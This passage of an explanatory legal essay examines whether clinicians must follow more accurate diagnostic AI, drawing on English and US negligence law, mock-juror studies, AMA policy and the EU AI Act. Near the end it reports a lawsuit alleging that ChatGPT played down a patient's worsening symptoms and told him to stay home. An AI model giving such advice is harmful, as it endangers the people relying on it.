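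A third argument uses the American judge Learned Hand's formula for reasonable care. Under the formula, someone should take a precaution if B < PL, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Berz argues that AI's opacity makes the probability too uncertain for the formula to settle whether a doctor should use it. That is fair for an untested system. But a hospital that has followed up cases where its doctors disagreed with a detector can estimate how often the dismissed flags were correct, even without knowing how the detector works.

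Berz also worries that a duty based on average accuracy would sacrifice patients from groups on which the AI does badly. A duty could make an exception for those groups, as long as clinicians did better than the AI with them. English consent law already gives such patients some protection. Under *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), doctors must tell patients about risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. Berz thinks doctors may therefore have to tell patients when an AI is known to be less reliable for people like them. If the AI hasn't been tested on the patient's group and nobody knows of a problem, Berz thinks doctors may have no duty to mention the risk.

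### What would create a duty

On Berz's account, a clinician could come to have a legal duty to follow an AI's output if four conditions hold:

- using the system is lawful, which includes approval by the regulator
- a body with the right authority has endorsed it
- it suits this patient and this task
- the clinician can interpret the output in clinical terms

For the second condition, Berz has in mind organisations such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance to the National Health Service. Regulatory approval alone isn't enough, because it permits doctors to use a device without telling them to. NICE also examines whether the device works well in practice and is worth its cost. Courts already treat compliance with NICE guidance as strong evidence of reasonable care, and they expect doctors who depart from it to explain why.

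Endorsement would have the same effect for AI. A doctor could depart from an endorsed system's output but would need a reason, such as a known limitation of the tool or something about the patient. Berz, discussing the duty to use an AI at all, says that "mere unease" is not enough and that criticism must rest on evidence, for example that the training data were biased.

The resulting legal duty closely resembles the prima facie duty that Bjerring and Busch defend, but it comes from formal endorsement. Even a very accurate detector would create no legal duty if NICE had never assessed it. Berz allows that professional custom could eventually take the place of formal endorsement. This may matter a good deal for language models, since developers could replace a model before NICE had finished assessing it.

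### A proven tool that nobody can interpret

Berz's last condition is the most doubtful. Suppose a bleed detector has done well in large randomised trials and NICE endorses it, but it only flags bleeds and doesn't explain why. If a physician disregards a flag and the patient dies, the lack of an explanation may not excuse the physician.

Berz thinks that a recommendation can't easily create a duty to comply if the clinician has no way to question it, because clinicians have to be able to give reasons for what they do. That would excuse the physician from following the flag. But Berz protects only discretion that is exercised reasonably. Berz also says that in grave cases, the lack of a visible rationale may itself require clinicians who accept an AI's output to inquire further. The same should hold for clinicians who reject one. The physician could decline to believe the flag, but should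 at least have looked again or asked a colleague.

If the physician looked again, still saw nothing, and nobody else was available, Berz's condition would protect them for following the less reliable verdict. An expert defending this under *Bolitho* would have to justify giving the missing explanation more weight than the trials. That seems difficult, since doctors act every day on laboratory results they could not explain.

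The condition could also favour worse tools. Suppose one detector finds 96% of bleeds without showing why it flagged them, while another finds 90%, raises just as many false alarms, and displays a heat map. If the heat map counts as an interpretation, physicians could have a duty to follow the second detector but no duty to follow the first. A supplier could create the duty by adding a heat map that doesn't help physicians.

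Explanations can still be valuable. If the map showed that the detector had reacted to a metal clip from an earlier operation, the physician would have an excellent reason to dismiss the flag. Berz suggests that software should display the features behind an estimate, its uncertainty, and whether the patient is unlike those in the training data. The last two would help a physician decide when to overrule the system, though neither shows how it produced the estimate. Courts would do better to ask whether the physician had enough information to judge when to rely on the detector, and to treat an explanation as one source of that information.

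American regulators treat review by the physician partly as a substitute for their own review, whereas Berz requires both. The Los Angeles Times' *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (2026), an opinion piece by an emergency physician who has joined an AI company, describes guidance the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in January. If software lets a physician independently review the basis for its recommendation, the FDA does not regulate it as a medical device. Software that warns of dangerous drug interactions is the standard example. Opaque diagnostic software generally stays under the device rules, so its maker must satisfy the regulator instead of relying on the physician to check each output. In the United States, the tools that are easiest to interpret might therefore never have needed the approval that Berz's first condition seems to demand.

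### When the clinician follows a wrong verdict

Berz imagines a clinician who uses an AI to look for early brain tumours. The AI fails to flag one, the clinician does not investigate further, and the delay causes irreversible harm. If NICE had recommended the system, relying on it would ordinarily count as reasonable.

This protection weakens if the clinician used the system for a purpose or a patient it was not designed for, ignored a warning in its instructions, or knew that it gave inconsistent answers. It also weakens if other evidence pointed to a tumour. A patient with worsening headaches and new weakness in one arm needs further investigation, whatever the AI's result. But a clinician who confirms an opaque system's result by examination or laboratory tests has usually acted reasonably in relying on it.

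Using a system is not negligent merely because it has a known error rate. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball flew out of a ground and injured a woman in the street. Balls had very rarely left the ground before, and the House of Lords held that the club had not been negligent in continuing to play. Berz compares this to using a beneficial AI that makes occasional mistakes despite reasonable safeguards. The comparison is closer if somebody monitors the mistakes for patterns. A hospital that knew its detector kept missing bleeds in one part of the brain would have a much weaker defence than the cricket club had.

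Patients may struggle to prove any of this, because hospitals and suppliers hold the records. Berz argues that opacity should not help a defendant who could have kept better evidence. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), an employer had failed to carry out required noise measurements, so the court judged a worker's evidence about the noise more favourably. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), the court did not hold a missing call log against the defendant, because nobody had a duty to keep it. A hospital that deleted a detector's outputs despite a duty to preserve them could expect a court to treat it like the employer in *Keefe*.

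Clinicians therefore have reason to record how they dealt with the AI's output, whether or not they accept it. A note such as "Flag noted, no blood seen on second reading, contrast given this morning" takes a few seconds to write. It would help a court tell a considered judgement from a careless one, and it could help the hospital learn later which reasons for overruling the detector were good.

### The American standard of care

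American courts have traditionally deferred to the medical profession on the standard of care even more than English courts do. A doctor who did what competent colleagues customarily did was not negligent. Under this rule, a physician has no duty to follow a more accurate AI until doing so becomes customary.

In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen pointed out that a physician who follows an AI's unusual advice gains no legal advantage if the advice is correct and helps the patient, but may be liable for departing from custom if it is wrong. The legally safest course is therefore to use AI only to confirm what one would have done anyway, which wastes much of the benefit of a more accurate system.

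Custom can change, however, and courts don't always accept it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios, but the court held the owners of these tugs liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a useful device. Courts seldom applied this reasoning to medicine. The best-known exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which eye doctors had not tested a woman for glaucoma until she was 32. Doctors did not routinely test people under 40, since only about one in 25,000 had the disease. The Washington Supreme Court found the eye doctors negligent anyway, because the test was cheap and harmless and could prevent blindness.

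Many states have since moved from judging physicians by customary practice towards asking what a reasonable physician would do. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law often influence judges, approved a restatement of malpractice law that no longer makes custom conclusive in every case. That makes it easier to argue that a profession has been too slow to rely on AI.

The law professors Michael Froomkin and Ian Kerr and the computer scientist Joelle Pineau first made that argument in full in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019). They argue that once machine-learning systems are demonstrably better at diagnosis, existing malpractice law will require physicians to use them. Hospitals will adopt the systems because they make fewer mistakes, and a physician who doesn't use them will then fall below ordinary practice. At first, doctors and machines may do best together because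 they make different kinds of mistakes. As the machines improve, it will become harder to defend a doctor who wrongly overrules one, so the law will push doctors to leave diagnosis to the machine.

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau warn that if most diagnoses in medical databases come from machines, later systems will learn largely from earlier ones, and fewer doctors will be able to notice when something has gone wrong. They propose changing the standard of care so that doctors keep a meaningful role in diagnosis.

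Their prediction depends on what "using" a system means. A physician who runs the detector, considers its flag and dismisses it for a good reason has used it. Malpractice law could easily come to require that much without requiring physicians to accept the output. Whether the law goes further will depend partly on evidence about what happens when physicians overrule AI. If clinicians' corrections make results worse, their proposed remedy, a legal rule that keeps clinicians involved in every diagnosis, will harm some of today's patients to preserve expertise for later ones. Auditing the machine's diagnoses against surgery and follow-up scans might protect future patients with less harm to today's.

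### What mock jurors decide

Juries decide many malpractice cases in the United States, so physicians have reason to care how ordinary people judge their decisions to follow or reject AI advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four short stories. In each story, an AI recommended standard or non-standard treatment, a physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed.

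When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the physician more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. Rejecting advice to provide non-standard care did not give the physician similar protection. Jurors may therefore be less attached to custom than Price, Gerke and Cohen's analysis suggests. But the stories were about treatment, so they show little about how jurors would view a disagreement over a diagnosis.

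Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) studied disagreements over diagnosis in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. They asked 1,334 US adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Only the information about the AI changed between versions of each story.

| What participants learned about the AI | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
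|---|---|---|
| It also missed the abnormality | 50% | 64% |
| It found the abnormality | 73% | 79% |
| It found the abnormality, and many of its flags are false alarms | 49% | 73% |

Participants judged a radiologist much more harshly for missing something the AI had found. This is partly reasonable, because a flag is a reason to look again. But a juror who hears only that the AI was right may think any competent radiologist would have believed it. In the emergency department imagined at the start, about three in four flags are false alarms, so a radiologist who dismisses one is usually right. Telling participants about false alarms removed the AI's effect in the bleed case, but in the lung cancer case the reduction was small and not statistically significant.

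How a clinician uses the AI can also affect how jurors judge them. In the Penn State experiment described at the start, mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's flag. A hospital might respond by having radiologists read every scan twice. That would probably reassure a jury, but the legally safer order isn't necessarily the more accurate one. In Everett and colleagues' trial with a language model, physicians who gave their opinion first scored slightly lower than those who saw the AI's opinion first.

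These percentages are not reliable forecasts of verdicts, because real jurors hear experts from both sides, receive instructions from a judge and deliberate together. They are even less useful for predicting outcomes in England, where judges decide clinical negligence claims without a jury.

The two experiments with radiologists also concern only missed disease, so they don't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who accepted a false alarm and exposed the patient to needless treatment. If such patients rarely sue, radiologists who fear liability will learn to act on every flag. They would then follow the AI when it flags a bleed, but not necessarily when it doesn't.

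### Protection for physicians who decline AI advice

On 9 November 2026 the American Medical Association's House of Delegates, which sets its policy, voted to seek laws that would shield physicians from negligence claims for not using an AI tool or for rejecting its advice. NewsBreak reports that the policy would also make the vendor, manufacturer or distributor liable when a defective clinical AI product harms a patient.

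Other AMA documents put more responsibility on physicians than this policy might suggest. A resolution drafted for the AMA's 2024 annual meeting said that liability inherent in the software should fall on developers, not on users who have no control over it, but added, "Ultimately, it is the physician's responsibility to uphold the standard of care." The AMA's release on its 2026 liability framework calls for clear accountability to protect patients. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems.

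Protecting physicians who decline AI advice makes sense where the AI is unproven. Without that protection, a physician might follow a poor system because a jury would punish them for rejecting advice that turned out to be right. But protecting every refusal would also protect a physician who dismissed an AI flag without opening the scan.

Blanket protection for physicians who disagree with an AI could also leave some patients with nobody to sue. Suppose the detector correctly flags a bleed and the physician carelessly dismisses the flag. The vendor wouldn't be liable, because the product wasn't defective, and under blanket protection the physician wouldn't be liable either. The patient could sue only the hospital, and only if it had done something wrong. Under a narrower law, disagreeing with an AI would not in itself be evidence of negligence, and courts would still ask whether the physician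 had considered the flag with reasonable care.

Making vendors liable for defective products would help some patients harmed by wrong outputs. But a detector that misses four bleeds in 100, as its maker said it would, is not obviously defective when it misses one of those four. Even if a patient wins against the vendor, the hospital could end up paying if its contract has an enforceable indemnification clause, in which it agrees to cover the vendor's legal costs and damages. Bruce reports that the AMA's framework targets these clauses.

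Some states have begun to legislate. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) describes a California law, in force from January 2027, that requires health facilities to ensure that clinicians retain independent judgement when they use clinical AI. Pitts and Hennessy conclude in *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws* (2026) that hospitals and clinics, as well as developers, will be accountable for how AI behaves in care. A hospital that disciplined doctors for every departure from an AI's output would risk violating such a law. Clinicians could still be negligent, however, if they exercised their judgement carelessly.

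### No court has settled the question

No reported decision seems to have settled whether a clinician must follow an AI that is more accurate than they are. A mid-2025 commentary from CAFE said courts had not yet ruled on whether physicians have a duty to use superior AI. Berz's March 2026 analysis relies on older cases about other kinds of evidence and technology, and concludes that English doctors currently have no general duty to follow AI.

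The lawsuits that have attracted most attention since then concern people who consulted a chatbot themselves. Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenAI faces mounting lawsuits, state scrutiny over ChatGPT Health* describes a claim that Scott Winters filed in July 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT contributed to a nearly fatal clot in his lungs by playing down his worsening symptoms for months and telling him to stay at home. His claims against OpenAI include negligence, defective design and the unlicensed practice of medicine. A ruling could clarify when health advice from software counts as a defective product, but it would not decide what a physician owes a patient after seeing the software's output, because Winters got the advice directly from the chatbot.

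Both CAFE and Berz mention no-fault compensation, which would pay injured patients without requiring them to prove carelessness. CAFE suggests that hospitals, AI companies, insurers or governments could contribute to a fund. Such a scheme would help a patient if a good detector missed their bleed and their doctor acted reasonably. Courts would also less often have to decide whether the doctor should have followed the AI, though professional regulators might still consider that question.

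### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union has rules on overseeing medical AI but no common rule on negligence. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability, so claims against clinicians still depend mainly on national law.

The EU's AI Act classes AI medical devices as high-risk if an outside body has to assess them under the medical device rules. Article 14 requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must let those people understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. It must also let them disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. Under Article 26, hospitals that use such a system must monitor it and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

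These duties do not yet apply. Berz, writing in March 2026, gave that year as the Act's start. But the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Systems already on the market by then will generally fall under the duties only if their design later changes significantly, so hospitals may use older detectors outside these rules for years.

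Article 14 doesn't require physicians to follow or overrule an AI. A physician who accepted the detector's result every time could comply, provided they understood its limits and were able to reject its results. Berz expects the Act to affect negligence claims mostly through evidence. If a hospital has not kept the required logs, a court may draw conclusions in the patient's favour.

A revised EU Product Liability Directive will soon give patients a stronger claim against developers. It treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A patient who shows that a defect in the software caused an injury will not have to prove that the developer was negligent. If the software was correct and the physician wrongly rejected its output, the directive gives the patient no claim against the developer, and the patient will still have to prove that the physician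 or the hospital was negligent.
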